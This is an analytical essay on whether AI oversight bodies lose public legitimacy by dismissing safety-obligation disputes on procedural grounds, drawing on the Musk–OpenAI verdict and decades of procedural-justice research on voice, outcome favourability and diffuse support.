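# Public trust when disputes over AI safety obligations are settled on procedural grounds

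## What it means to settle a dispute on procedure, and what legitimacy is

An AI safety obligation is a duty that an AI developer or regulator owes the public, such as testing a system before release, reporting an accident, or keeping a promise in a company's founding documents. These duties come from statutes, contracts, licences and public pledges. Someone who believes that a developer or regulator has broken one can complain to a court, a supervisory agency or the committee behind a technical standard. That body may decide whether the duty was broken, or it may dismiss the complaint without deciding that question, because the complaint came too late, the person had no right to bring it, or the body has no power over the matter. In May 2026, for example, a jury in Oakland, California, found that Elon Musk had waited too long to sue OpenAI, so it never ruled on whether the company had violated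 its original nonprofit structure (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

Settling a dispute on procedure is lawful and often sensible. The worry is that people will think less of an institution that leaves a serious question unanswered, and that the bodies overseeing AI, many of them new, cannot withstand much loss of respect. Whether this worry is justified is mostly an empirical question, but the evidence is easy to misread without a few distinctions that everyday language blurs.

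### Merits and procedural grounds

The merits of a dispute over an obligation are the questions of whether the obligation existed and whether somebody broke it. A procedural ground is a reason for ending the dispute without deciding those questions, and a dispute closed on such a ground has a procedural ending.

Lawyers do not always use "on the merits" this way. The phrase originally described a judgment that passed directly on the substance of a claim, as Scalia (2001) explained for the US Supreme Court in *Semtek Intern. Inc. v. Lockheed Martin Corp*, but American courts gradually extended it to some judgments that do not, including dismissals for lateness. The Restatement of Judgments, an influential summary of American law, dropped the phrase because it might mislead, but the US federal courts' rulebook still uses it. Under *Rule 41. Dismissal of Actions*, most involuntary dismissals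 count as rulings on the merits unless the judge states otherwise, with exceptions for lack of jurisdiction, a case filed in the wrong place and a missing party. So a newspaper reader who learns that a judge dismissed a claim "on the merits" cannot be sure that the judge considered its substance. The older sense is the useful one for asking what the public learns from a ruling.

Procedural grounds differ in what they leave open.

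| Ground | What the deciding body finds | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Lateness | The limitation period, the time allowed for bringing a claim, has run out | As a rule nothing |
| Standing | The complainant has too little at stake to bring this dispute | The same complaint from somebody else |
| Wrong body | It has no power over the matter | The same complaint elsewhere |
| Defective form | The filing lacks something that the rules require | The same complaint after a "cure", meaning a correction |
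| Decision not to investigate | The complaint does not merit staff time | Everything, though nobody is working on it |
| Badly made rule | The agency skipped a required step when it wrote the rule | The rule's subject, if the agency starts again |

The table simplifies the law, because a dismissal for lateness does not always end a dispute in every court. In *Semtek*, a company sued the manufacturer Lockheed Martin in California, which allowed two years for such claims, and lost because it had missed the deadline. It had also brought the same claims in Maryland, where it was on time because the limit was three years. The Maryland courts dismissed the case anyway, reasoning that the California dismissal had settled it. Scalia replied that the dismissal barred the company from filing again in the same California federal court, but that this was not enough to bar the claims in other states'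 courts.

Conversely, a dismissal for lack of standing can end a dispute more fully than it seems to. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously threw out a challenge to decisions by the Food and Drug Administration, the US drug regulator, that had widened access to the abortion pill mifepristone. Howe's *Supreme Court preserves access to abortion pill* reports that the doctors and medical groups behind the suit had no legal right to sue, and that the justices did not reach the merits. In theory a better-placed plaintiff could try again, but a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, written after the oral argument, pointed out that in some cases no one has standing under current law. The Court accepted this, writing that federal courts "may never need to decide some contested legal questions", a passage that lawyers for state officials quoted the same day in *State Defendants' Notice of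 Supplemental Authority* (2024), a filing in another case.

Dismissal for a defective form seems the mildest case, because the complainant can correct the filing and return. American judges call this dismissal "without prejudice". According to the legal dictionary that Scalia quotes, however, the complainant must refile within the limitation period. Somebody who spends two years before the wrong agency, or who learns of a missing signature a week after the deadline, may be unable to refile. Anyone counting how many disputes remain "open" after a procedural ending should therefore count how many complainants refiled.

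A decision not to investigate is harder for the public to see than other procedural outcomes. The complainant often receives only a short letter, with no hearing or published judgment. The regulator can usually reconsider, so in principle this leaves the dispute more open than the other outcomes do, but a complaint can remain uninvestigated for years.

The last row concerns rules rather than complaints. In July 2025 a US appeals court struck down a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule that required businesses to offer an easy way to cancel subscriptions. The FTC, the consumer-protection agency, had estimated the rule's economic effect at under $100 million and so declined to carry out a preliminary analysis of alternatives. The National Law Review's *Eighth Circuit Vacates FTC's "Click-to-Cancel" Negative Option Rule* (2025) reports that the court found the estimate wrong and held that omitting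 the analysis had deprived businesses of a chance to take part. Bloomberg Government's *FTC's Click-to-Cancel Rule Vacated by Federal Appeals Court* (2025) reports that the judges said they did not endorse the sales practices the rule targeted, but called the procedural deficiencies "fatal". The court did not need to decide whether companies should make cancelling easy.

### A fair procedure is something else

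Procedural justice is the fairness of how an authority reaches a decision, as distinct from the fairness of the result. It is different from deciding a dispute on a procedural ground, as two invented cases show.

Suppose a company has publicly promised to let outsiders test its models before release, and a schoolteacher complains that it released one untested. The teacher could lose in at least two ways. In the first, a tribunal hears the case for three days. The chair lets the teacher speak at length, carefully questions both sides, and afterwards sends ten clear pages explaining that the complaint arrived five weeks after the deadline. In the second, an official gives the teacher ten minutes, interrupts twice, and announces that the promise was binding but the company kept it, because outsiders did test the model.

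The long hearing gave the teacher ample voice, the chance to put one's case to the decision-maker before the decision. It also did well on most of the criteria that the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed in 1976 for judging procedures, among them consistency, freedom from bias and ethical conduct. It is harder to assess on accuracy, another of Leventhal's criteria, because the tribunal got a date right but did not rule on the tests, so nothing the teacher said about the tests could have changed the result. The short hearing was poor by nearly every criterion, and the official who interrupted may well have missed something, but it gave the teacher an answer about the tests.

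John Rawls's account of procedural justice helps explain why the long hearing can still leave something missing. In what Rawls called pure procedural justice, the procedure itself determines the right result, so whoever wins a fair lottery is the rightful winner. A trial is different because whether somebody broke an obligation is a matter of fact, and the trial can get it wrong. Treating people courteously during the trial does not establish whether the obligation was broken.

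Being heard and being answered can vary separately, so a study that compares a rushed dismissal with a patient ruling on the merits changes both at once. The two are also hard to separate in real cases, because courts tend to deal with procedural grounds early and on paper, so complainants who get no answer have often had little hearing either. Musk, who got three weeks of testimony before his claims were ruled too late, is an exception. A procedural ground can also enforce procedural justice, as when the appeals court struck down the FTC's rule because the agency had deprived businesses of a say.

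### Legitimacy, support and trust

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes a descriptive and a normative meaning of legitimacy. In the descriptive sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, an authority is legitimate when people believe that it is entitled to decide and that they ought to obey it. This belief is called perceived legitimacy. In the normative sense, an authority is legitimate when it really has that entitlement, whatever people believe. A regime with good propaganda can be widely perceived as legitimate without having any normative legitimacy, while a sound regulator that few people have heard of may have normative legitimacy but little perceived legitimacy.

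The political theorist David Beetham objected that Weber's version covers people's beliefs about whether an institution is legitimate but leaves out their beliefs about what would justify it. For Beetham, power is legitimate when it "can be justified in terms of their beliefs". Citizens may respect a court and also think that courts exist to establish whether powerful companies kept their obligations. A long run of cases that ended on procedural grounds without answering that question would then fail the citizens' own standard, perhaps well before polls showed a drop in respect.

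That would not mean the court had lost its right to decide. Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate and still unjust, and a deadline that leaves one wrong without a remedy is, at most, an injustice. Most of the evidence on disputes settled on procedure concerns perceived legitimacy, which does not establish normative legitimacy.

Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that legitimacy is a separate aim from alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the right objectives safely. Abiri cites social media as evidence. Platforms made it much easier for people to reach an audience, but the public still questioned why a handful of firms should set the rules of speech. On this view, even an accurate decision looks arbitrary to people who cannot see the reasons for it. They want, among other things, a "credible second look", meaning an accessible challenge before an impartial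 reviewer who can put things right. An overseer with a good safety record would still have to provide one.

Two further terms matter for measurement. Outcome favourability is how far a decision matches what the person judging it wanted. Diffuse support, the political scientist David Easton's term, is lasting goodwill toward an institution that does not depend on agreeing with its latest decision. A court with strong diffuse support can disappoint half the country and still expect people to obey its rulings. A fall in approval right after an unpopular ruling may therefore matter very little, while one that persists after people have forgotten the ruling may matter a great deal.

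Trust is a looser idea than legitimacy: it is the expectation that somebody will act honestly and competently where one cannot check. A person can trust a regulator's staff while denying the regulator's right to decide. Trust is also always in someone or something, and Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, insist that trust in an AI system's competence, trust in technology companies and trust in government regulators are not interchangeable. Distrust is more than the absence of trust, since the two can exist together at high levels. Verhoest and colleagues (2024), in *Trust and distrust in public governance settings*, found this when they asked several kinds of stakeholders in nine countries about regulatory agencies. A survey with one question about "trust in AI governance" could easily miss a real loss of trust, or attribute it to the wrong institution.

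More trust in an overseer is not always better. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, calls more trust "not an intelligent aim", because people who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with their savings had too much of it. The sensible aim is to trust the trustworthy and no one else. *Is a Crisis of Trust Necessarily a Bad Thing?*, by Stoker, Jennings and Norris, distinguishes four cases: skeptical trust, where people rightly trust an institution; skeptical mistrust, where they rightly mistrust it; compliant trust, where they trust an institution that does not deserve it; and cynical mistrust, where they mistrust one that deserves trust. The paper also compares public confidence with World Bank estimates of the quality of government across 58 societies. The comparison is broad-brush, but it puts Norway and Sweden among the places where high confidence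 looks earned, and China and Russia among those where confidence exceeds performance.

AI researchers give a similar warning. In *Worthy of Trust?*, Maggetti and Busuioc (2025) call trust "manufactured" when it does not reflect the quality of the underlying system, and they complain that much work on trustworthy AI looks for ways to raise trust without asking whether it is warranted. Flanders and Nungsari describe the pair's 2026 article of the same title as an argument for calibrated trust, which is based on vulnerability, accountability and demonstrated trustworthiness. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) go further, arguing that distrust is justified when the setting gives people good reason to think that others are using a system against their interests, and that this distrust may be necessary for meaningful trust later.

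So a fall in trust after a dispute is settled on procedure may be justified or mistaken, and it could be the same size in either case. If a regulator used a missing form as an excuse to avoid a hard case against a powerful developer, people are right to trust it less, and the regulator should change its conduct. If a court applied the deadline it applies to everyone and the public concluded that somebody had bribed the judge, that is cynical mistrust, and a better explanation might restore trust.

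O'Neill's Gresham College lecture on auditing, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, suggests a drawback of procedural endings that does not depend on what anyone thinks of the court. Audit deserves to be linked with trust only because, done well, it shows who is trustworthy and who is not, and so gives people reasons to grant or refuse trust. The public similarly learns from a ruling on the merits whether a developer kept its word. After a procedural ending, people must decide how far to trust the developer without that information.

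### The argument, and what would refute it

The case against procedural endings in AI oversight runs through five premises to a recommendation, which is the sixth step.

1. A procedural ending leaves the merits unanswered. In law this is close to a definition, but the public may see it differently. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer told reporters that the Musk verdict confirmed the suit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", as Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports, although the jury had found only that it was late. If surveys showed that most people read a dismissal as clearing the defendant, they would believe they had their answer, and the rest of the argument would have little to work on.

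2. People judge authorities largely by whether they hear the parties and answer them. Abiri, relying on the psychologist Tom Tyler's research, holds that people accept even adverse decisions more readily when they come with intelligible reasons. Studies in which judgments followed outcome favourability alone would refute the premise. So would a subtler result, in which the hearing mattered and the answer did not, so that the schoolteacher's three courteous days left as good an impression as three courteous days and a verdict.

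3. A procedural ending therefore lowers perceived legitimacy by more than losing on the merits does. The fair test describes one dispute to randomly assigned groups, with the same loser and the same treatment, and changes only the ground of the decision. No gap would refute the premise, and a gap in the other direction is quite possible. A deadline is impersonal, and a complainant who hears "too late" can go on believing the complaint was right, which a complainant who hears "wrong" finds harder.

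4. The loss reaches onlookers and sticks to the institution. This fails if only the parties care, or if the effect is gone within weeks. It also fails if the blame lands elsewhere, on the complainant who dawdled or the legislature that set the deadline.

5. AI oversight depends heavily on public support. For Abiri, voluntary compliance, cooperation and durable policy all rest on the public's recognition of an authority. Robles and Mallinson (2025), in *Artificial intelligence technology, public trust, and effective governance*, likewise treat public trust as necessary for governing an emerging technology. The counter-evidence would be an unloved agency that gets results anyway, because developers obey its fines and licence conditions. The premise also needs to specify whose support counts. An AI regulator deals directly with a small number of firms, and the wider public may affect it mainly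 through the politicians who set its budget and powers.

6. AI oversight bodies should therefore build their processes to answer. Evidence about costs could defeat this even if all five premises hold. Answers to stale or badly argued disputes may be wrong, and wrong answers might cost more support than silence. Or a cheaper remedy might do the job, such as a clear explanation of the deadline together with directions to a body that can still act.

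The first four premises form a causal chain, so if any of them is false, the conclusion does not follow. Premise 3 looks like the weakest, because it makes a comparison that people rarely test directly. Even if it is false, the recommendation would still be supported by O'Neill's reason that the public needs to know which developers keep their obligations, whether or not this changes anyone's opinion of the court. That reason also limits how a body may follow the recommendation. An overseer that published answers only because answers poll well, without working to get them right, would be manufacturing trust in Maggetti and Busuioc's sense.

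## Why people accept decisions that go against them

The second premise in the case against procedural endings is that people judge an authority largely by whether it hears the parties and answers them. Psychologists have studied the effect of being heard for about fifty years, and court administrators have taken their results seriously. Court Review, a journal for American judges, quotes the court researcher David Rottman, who calls a sense that courts use fair processes "the strongest predictor by far" of public approval. In more recent experiments by political scientists in Sweden and Norway, the choice of procedure hardly mattered compared with whether people got the result they wanted. Neither set of findings looks like a product of chance, but the researchers did not all measure the same thing.

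### Control, rules and belonging

The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker started the field in the 1970s by asking American students to imagine conflicts and compare ways of settling them. As MacCoun's review *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (2005) explains, their theory distinguishes decision control, which is power over the result, from process control, which is power over the evidence and arguments the decision-maker hears. People who bargain keep both. In mediation they give up some process control but can still refuse the deal. In an idealised adversarial trial, they hand the decision to a judge but keep control of their own case. Before an inquisitor, who both investigates and decides, they give up both kinds of control. A strong majority of the students thought the adversarial procedure was the fairest, even though Thibaut and Walker had left words like "lawyer"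 and "judge" out of the descriptions.

Their explanation was that people want control over the process because it helps them win. Someone who has to let a stranger decide will at least want a say in what the stranger hears. If so, being heard matters only when it can change the decision. A complainant would gain nothing from a long hearing before a tribunal that is bound to dismiss the complaint as late, and the schoolteacher who got three days of courteous hearing and no ruling on the tests would have good reason to feel cheated.

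Gerald Leventhal thought that people care about more than control. His criteria for a fair procedure are consistency, freedom from bias, accuracy, ethical conduct, a way to correct mistakes, and attention to the concerns of everyone affected. Deadlines do well on consistency and freedom from bias because they apply equally to everyone. They do badly on correction because dismissing a late complaint leaves any error by the developer or regulator uncorrected. Leventhal's list gives no weights, so we cannot infer from it whether the public would think such a dismissal fair on balance.

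Allan Lind and Tom Tyler, the psychologists who dominated the field from the late 1980s, offered a different reason why people care about procedure. In their group-value model, disputants take a fair procedure as a sign that a group they care about values and respects them (Sivasubramaniam and Heuer, *Decision Makers and Decision Recipients*). People depend on groups and have to let others make decisions for them, which exposes them to neglect and exploitation. They therefore watch how an authority behaves for signs of whether it is neutral, means well and regards them as full members. Politeness matters in this model because it is one of those signs. MacCoun lists several findings that fit the model, including that fair treatment has more effect on people who identify strongly with the group, and less on members of ethnic minorities who identify strongly with their own community and only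 weakly with the wider society.

The two accounts disagree about cases in which people speak too late to affect the decision. Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley studied such a case in 1990, in an experiment where students worked on a scheduling task. Some students gave their views before the experimenter set a target, some gave them only after the target was announced, and some had no say. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, those who spoke afterwards rated it less fair, and those with no say rated it least fair. Thibaut and Walker's account can explain why students thought it fairer to speak before the decision than after it, but it does not easily explain why they thought speaking afterwards was fairer than having no say.

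The experiment concerned a target for a laboratory task, so its stakes were trivial compared with those of a lawsuit. Still, the result supports the claim that people value a hearing. It also suggests that they may value a hearing even when it cannot change the outcome. If so, a courteous hearing might satisfy people well enough even when their case is then dismissed as too late and their complaint is never decided.

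Evidence from New Jersey suggests that people want an answer as well as a fair hearing. In the 1980s the state sent car-accident claims worth up to $15,000 to arbitration, which consisted of a short, informal hearing and an award that either side could reject. Officials expected fewer trials, but few of these cases had been going to trial anyway. Instead, private settlements fell from 92% to 45% of cases because litigants preferred the hearing. In surveys, they gave telling their side of the story as their main reason, ahead of winning or saving money. MacCoun, who worked on the evaluation, describes arbitration as giving litigants what they wanted from trials: a chance to present the case, respectful treatment, and "a verdict on the merits". Because arbitration provided all three together, the New Jersey figures don't show how many litigants would have been content without the verdict.

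### Real litigants in a Dutch court

Students in experiments have little to lose, so studies of people with a fine or a benefit at stake deserve more weight. In one of the most careful, Grootelaar and van den Bos approached 827 people between August and December 2015 as they waited for their hearings at the district court of the Mid-Netherlands. Of these, 483 agreed to fill in one questionnaire before the hearing and another straight after it. Among the 483, 163 were appealing traffic fines, 148 faced charges such as theft or fraud before a single judge, and 172 were contesting decisions by public authorities, mostly about social benefits.

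After the hearing, the litigants used a seven-point scale to rate eleven statements about their treatment, such as "I was able to voice my opinions" and "The judge was impartial". They also rated six statements about their trust in the judge and seven about whether they had done well and whether the outcome was just.

Litigants who felt fairly treated trusted the judge far more, with a standardised coefficient of 0.76 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. Outcomes also mattered, but less. Among the 241 litigants who knew their result and had answered all the relevant questions, the coefficient was 0.63 for perceived fairness and 0.24 for a favourable outcome. Perceived fairness accounted for about 40% of the differences in trust, and the outcome for about 6%. Fair treatment counted for more among people with bad results, which is consistent with the idea that fair procedure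 helps people accept losing. But this effect explained only one further percent of the differences, and when the researchers looked at each type of case separately, they found it only among the traffic fines.

These numbers look like strong evidence that good hearings build trust, but one reason to discount them is that each person rated fairness and trust within the same few minutes. The two attitudes overlapped so much (they correlated at 0.79 once the researchers allowed for measurement error) that a general liking or dislike of the judge could have produced much of the association. One of the trust statements was even about whether the judge had made the right decision.

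People probably also revise their view of a hearing once they learn the result. In benefit cases the judge usually rules in writing six weeks after the hearing, so Grootelaar and van den Bos could question about seventy litigants before and after they knew the ruling. Their average rating of the procedure's fairness dropped from 5.81 to 5.45, even though the hearing was already over when they gave the first rating. Fading memory may explain some of the drop, but learning the result is the likelier explanation.

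Dutch administrative judges can also end a case on procedural grounds by declaring the appeal inadmissible. The researchers did not compare litigants who got that ruling with those who lost on the substance, and they had too few administrative cases with known results to do so reliably.

Other studies of people with real disputes agree with the Dutch one. MacCoun reports that among litigants in nine US states who had to go through non-binding arbitration in federal court, the decision to accept the award depended more on how fair they thought the process was (0.47) than on the size of the award (0.20). Among Californians who had dealt with the police or the courts, acceptance of the result depended mostly on whether they found the authority trustworthy (0.46) and their treatment fair (0.32), and little on whether they thought the outcome was fair (0.09). When the researchers asked about actual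 compliance, however, these figures fell to 0.12, 0.06 and 0.07. Fair procedure therefore seems to do much more to make people accept a decision than to make them comply with it.

### What an authority can actually choose

All the litigant studies start from perceived fairness. A court or regulator can choose whether to hold a hearing, who decides, and what reasons to publish, but not how fair people will perceive it to be. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) uses this difference to make the most serious challenge that the procedural-justice literature has faced.

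In their model, an authority decides by some actual arrangement, people judge how fair the arrangement was, and this judgement affects whether they accept the decision. The arrangement's effect on acceptance is therefore its effect on perceived fairness multiplied by the effect of perceived fairness on acceptance. If the first effect is weak, the product is small however strong the second is. Outcome favourability also affects acceptance, both directly and by changing how fair people think the arrangement was. Most earlier research had examined only one of the two effects in the product. In 2009, the Swedish team reviewed 500 articles on procedural fairness and found only 52 that had experimentally varied the actual arrangement. Only three of those looked specifically at whether people accepted the decision.

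Researchers ran 27 experimental comparisons, and one further check, of how people respond to decisions made in different ways. Eighteen of the 27 were vignette experiments, in which people read a short scenario. In a typical one, participants gave their opinion on banning religious symbols in local schools, then read that a referendum, the local council or expert officials had decided for or against a ban. The other nine took place in high-school classes. The researchers gave each class about $290 on average and asked it to choose between donating the money to Doctors Without Borders and spending it on a party. After about 20 minutes of discussion, the class decided by a method the researchers had picked at random. In one version, the person running the session overrode the first vote and made everyone vote again.

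In the first experiment, researchers recruited 312 adults at Gothenburg's central station and compared a referendum with a decision by experts. All effects are on scales from 0 to 1. Holding a referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.285, and a rise from 0 to 1 in perceived fairness raised acceptance by 0.378. The referendum therefore raised acceptance by 0.108 through perceived fairness (0.285 × 0.378), but a tiny direct effect in the other direction reduced the total gain to 0.097. Getting the preferred outcome raised acceptance by 0.397. Of that, 0.074 came about because winners thought the procedure fairer, and the rest was direct.

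| Who decided what | Procedures compared | Effect of the better procedure on acceptance | Effect of getting the preferred outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, ban on religious symbols | Referendum or experts | 0.097 | 0.397 |
| School classes, expert decides about the money | Students could or could not discuss it first | 0.015 (not significant) | 0.177 |
| School classes, vote about the money | Students could or could not discuss it first | 0.014 (not significant) | 0.364 |
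| School classes, vote about the money | Neutral or biased organiser | 0.135 | 0.249 |
| 1,001 Swedes, ban on begging | Referendum or local council | 0.024 (not significant) | 0.416 |

Across the 27 comparisons by Esaiasson and colleagues, the unweighted average effect on acceptance was 0.33 for the outcome and 0.04 for the arrangement, a ratio of about eight to one. They write that the outcome mattered about twice as much as the arrangement, but that is true only of the few closest cases. The outcome had a significant effect in all 27 comparisons, and the arrangement had one in seven of them. The second and third rows of the table should worry anyone who expects hearings to win acceptance, because students who could speak before the expert decided thought the procedure fairer but were hardly more willing to accept the decision.

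The 27 comparisons came from only twelve rounds of data collection, so several share participants, and most participants were Swedish teenagers. The last row is a partial exception, since it comes from a random sample of adults and concerned a live political controversy. A more important limit is that most of the experiments compared respectable procedures with one another, and there is little reason to expect Swedes to reject a decision because a council took it. The effect was among the largest in the set when the organiser openly cheated. Also, somebody decided the actual question in every experiment. Participants learned that the symbols were banned or allowed, or that the money went to charity or to the party, but never that the matter would stay undecided because someone had missed a deadline.

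Esaiasson and colleagues point out that most research on procedural fairness concerns decisions about individuals, such as a refused building permit, whereas they studied policies that bind many people at once. A complaint against an AI developer has something of both. It resembles a court case for the person who complained, so the Dutch litigants are the better comparison. But for people who read about it in the news, it is closer to a public decision on which they already have an opinion, like the ban on begging. The fourth premise, that the loss of legitimacy reaches onlookers, therefore depends on people who resemble the Swedish participants more than the Dutch ones.

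Norwegian evidence is consistent with the Swedish evidence. Arnesen's *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* reports two survey experiments on the general population that compared the effects of having influence over a decision and liking the result. People who got the decision they preferred found it much more acceptable, while having influence generally made no difference. Arnesen had predicted in an earlier conference abstract that both would make a decision more legitimate.

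### Listening, explaining and giving way

An authority can offer people more than influence. In *Responsiveness Beyond Policy Satisfaction*, Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson (2016) asked whether politicians could soften an unwelcome decision by listening to citizens, explaining themselves, or giving way to the majority. They gave 975 Swedes a scenario about liberalising immigration. One group read that politicians had decided without much public debate, a second that they had closely followed a public debate, and a third that they had both followed the debate closely and explained their thinking. The politicians then either went ahead with the proposal or withdrew it.

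On a scale from 0 to 10, listening raised people's willingness to comply by 1.2 points and their trust in the politicians by about the same amount. Getting the decision they preferred raised compliance by 3.1 points and trust by 3.3. Doing what most people wanted had no measurable further effect once the researchers accounted for whether the participant personally liked the result. Listening therefore had roughly a third of the effect of getting the preferred decision. This was considerably more than most of the arrangements in the table achieved, and it did not require the politicians to change their policy.

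The experiment gives some support to the part of the second premise about hearing people, but little to the part about answering them. Adding an explanation to listening left willingness to comply slightly lower (1.0 instead of 1.2) and trust slightly higher (1.3 instead of 1.2), so explaining made almost no difference. The "explanation" was a single sentence reporting that the politicians had explained themselves, and it gave no reasons that could have convinced participants. No group read about politicians who explained without listening. The scenario without listening also described a decision taken with little public debate, so part of the apparent effect of listening may come from having had a debate at all.

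A survey experiment with 1,243 respondents varied whether people saw arguments for a decision. Seeing the arguments did not make people consider the decision more legitimate, and it may have widened the gap between those who liked the result and those who did not. Involving experts and citizens helped somewhat, which fits the idea that people care who took part. Similarly, Rasmussen and Reher (2022) found in *(Inequality in) Interest Group Involvement and the Legitimacy of Policy Making* that consulting interest groups does less for legitimacy when some kinds of group are included and others are not. An AI regulator that hears mostly from developers may therefore gain less legitimacy from consultation.

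The Swedish team then looked for the same pattern outside the survey. A prosperous municipality, which they call Suburbia, had proposed a school reorganisation that would affect nearly 700 children. About 500 people signed a petition against it, and 214 of them answered questionnaires before and after the decision. The politicians compromised and spared some of the schools. Before the decision, 95% of the parents had a negative view of the plan. Afterwards 47% were satisfied, which is about what one would expect if parents judged the decision only by what happened to their own child's school.

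Every parent had watched the same politicians go through the same process, yet parents disagreed about whether the politicians had listened. Satisfied parents rated the politicians' responsiveness 1.7 points higher, on a ten-point scale, than dissatisfied parents who had started from the same view of them. The researchers could not directly observe which parents had got what they wanted, and they measured satisfaction and responsiveness in the same questionnaire, so some parents may have been satisfied partly because they thought the politicians were responsive. But in the immigration experiment, where the researchers controlled the result, people who got the decision they liked also rated the politicians' responsiveness higher, by 1.2 points.

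### How both can be right

The two literatures look contradictory mostly because the word "procedure" covers both what an authority does and what people think of it. Research in Tyler's tradition shows that perceived fairness predicts acceptance and trust, and the Swedish experiments confirm this. Perceived fairness had a significant effect on acceptance in all 27 comparisons, and in many of them it was larger than the direct effect of the outcome. But in 25 of the 27, people who got the outcome they wanted thought the procedure fairer, and the outcome often affected perceived fairness as much as the procedure itself did. A loser who calls the hearing a sham is giving a sincere reason for not accepting the result, but might have called the same hearing fair after winning.

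It also matters what people are judging. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) noted in their review that the fairness of the result counts for more in people's satisfaction with a decision, and the fairness of the procedure for more in their opinion of the institution behind it. Esaiasson's team asked mainly whether people accepted a particular decision, while Grootelaar and van den Bos asked whether they trusted the judge, so both findings can be correct. Legitimacy is closer to the second question, and Esaiasson's team concede that fair arrangements may build trust over the long run even if they do little for any one decision. The immigration experiment is a reason not to rely too heavily on this distinction, though, because the outcome changed trust in the politicians (3.3 points) as much as it changed willingness to comply.

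Procedure may sometimes count for little. The psychologist Linda Skitka has found that people with strong moral convictions about the right result pay less attention to how an authority reached its decision. When participants had independent evidence that a defendant was innocent, they thought a conviction unfair however proper the trial had been. Likewise, someone who is sure that a company released a dangerous AI system will not be won over by a well-run hearing.

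Given this, reforming procedures may still help, but it is up to reformers to show that it does. In policing, where they have tried hardest, *The Limits of Procedural Justice* finds convincing evidence that people who see the police as fair also tend to see them as legitimate, but little evidence so far that deliberate efforts to make policing fairer substantially improve public cooperation.

A complainant whose case is dismissed as late gets the same unfavourable outcome as one who loses on the merits. The strong effect of outcome favourability in the Swedish results therefore cannot show whether leaving the question unanswered does extra damage. It does suggest that any such damage is smaller than the damage an authority suffers by disappointing people. A survey taken after an unpopular dismissal will measure both together.

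### Goodwill that comes first

Tyler argues that fair procedures lead people to see an institution as legitimate, and that this legitimacy leads them to accept its policies. The political scientist James Gibson has argued since 1989 that Tyler has the causal order backwards, and that people who already see an institution as legitimate give it the benefit of the doubt and therefore see its procedures as fair.

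Gibson used the 1987 General Social Survey, a large survey of Americans, to test whether perceived fairness leads people to accept decisions. Perceived fairness was associated with legitimacy (0.42) and legitimacy with acceptance (0.15), but fairness had no significant association with acceptance (0.05). Tyler and Kenneth Rasinski replied that their own theory implied this result. If fairness affects acceptance only through legitimacy, the association between them should be 0.42 times 0.15, or about 0.06. The reply is correct, but it does not settle the dispute, because the three numbers fit another explanation equally well. If legitimacy comes first and produces both the impression of fairness and the willingness to accept, the association between fairness and acceptance should also be about 0.06.

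An experiment could, in principle, show whether fair procedures make people see an institution as legitimate or whether people judge its procedures fair because they already see it as legitimate. Jeffery Mondak told some people that the US Supreme Court had been scrupulous in its procedures and found that this did not make them see the Court as more legitimate. MacCoun is unimpressed, because Mondak could vary only the description of the Court and not its behaviour, and concludes that the influence almost certainly runs in both directions. That seems right in general, but Mondak's result is hard to dismiss for AI regulation, because most people will know an AI regulator's procedures only by description.

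In later work, Gibson tries to explain where the prior goodwill comes from. Positivity theory holds that people who pay attention to courts, even because of a controversy, also see the symbols that set courts apart from ordinary politics, and that this renews their respect. Gibson, Lodge and Woodson (2014), in *Legitimacy, Losing, But Accepting*, tested the effect of these symbols on a nationally representative sample of Americans by showing some of them the robe, the gavel and the temple-like court building. Among people who knew little about the Supreme Court, the symbols strengthened the link between supporting the Court and going along with its rulings. They also removed the link between disappointment with a ruling and willingness to challenge it. The symbols' effect depended on how much a person already supported the Court, so they seem to draw on existing goodwill.

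If Gibson is even partly right, ending a case on procedural grounds will damage trust in some institutions much more than in others. An old court can tell people that they came too late and rely on diffuse support, which doesn't depend on the case. An AI office that opened two years ago and answers complaints by email has little of that support and lacks a court's symbols of authority. It also can't do much about this in the short run, because on Gibson's account a better hearing in this year's case mostly makes a difference to people who already trusted the office.

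### Voice as a way of keeping people quiet

MacCoun raises a different kind of objection. If the fair-process effect is as strong as Tyler believes, anyone in power who wants to deny people something can easily do so by letting them talk first. MacCoun therefore calls procedural fairness a double-edged sword, and connects it to the old Marxist worry about "false consciousness", that people may be content with arrangements that harm them because they misunderstand those arrangements.

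Procedures that make people feel heard can be used to get them to accept decisions they have little control over. In one case, lawyers had worked out a settlement they liked, but the plaintiff's lawyer expected the client to refuse it because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on a robe, sat her in the witness chair of an empty courtroom and listened to her story, after which she agreed to the settlement. An insurance executive asked MacCoun and a colleague how to make meetings with claims adjusters more formal, so that fewer customers would contest the company's decisions. MacCoun also recalls a 1952 essay by the sociologist Erving Goffman about con artists who, after fleecing a victim, leave someone behind to help him accept the loss and go home quietly. Tyler and Kathleen McGraw acknowledged this danger in 1986, writing that Americans learn to "focus on opportunities to speak rather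 than on actual control over decisions".

In the experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, students who spoke after the decision thought the procedure fairer than students who did not speak, although their views could not change the decision. This could be evidence that people have a legitimate need for recognition, which an authority is right to meet. It could also show that people will settle for being listened to. MacCoun's account does not rule out that the woman in the empty courtroom had a good settlement and only needed to tell someone what had happened to her.

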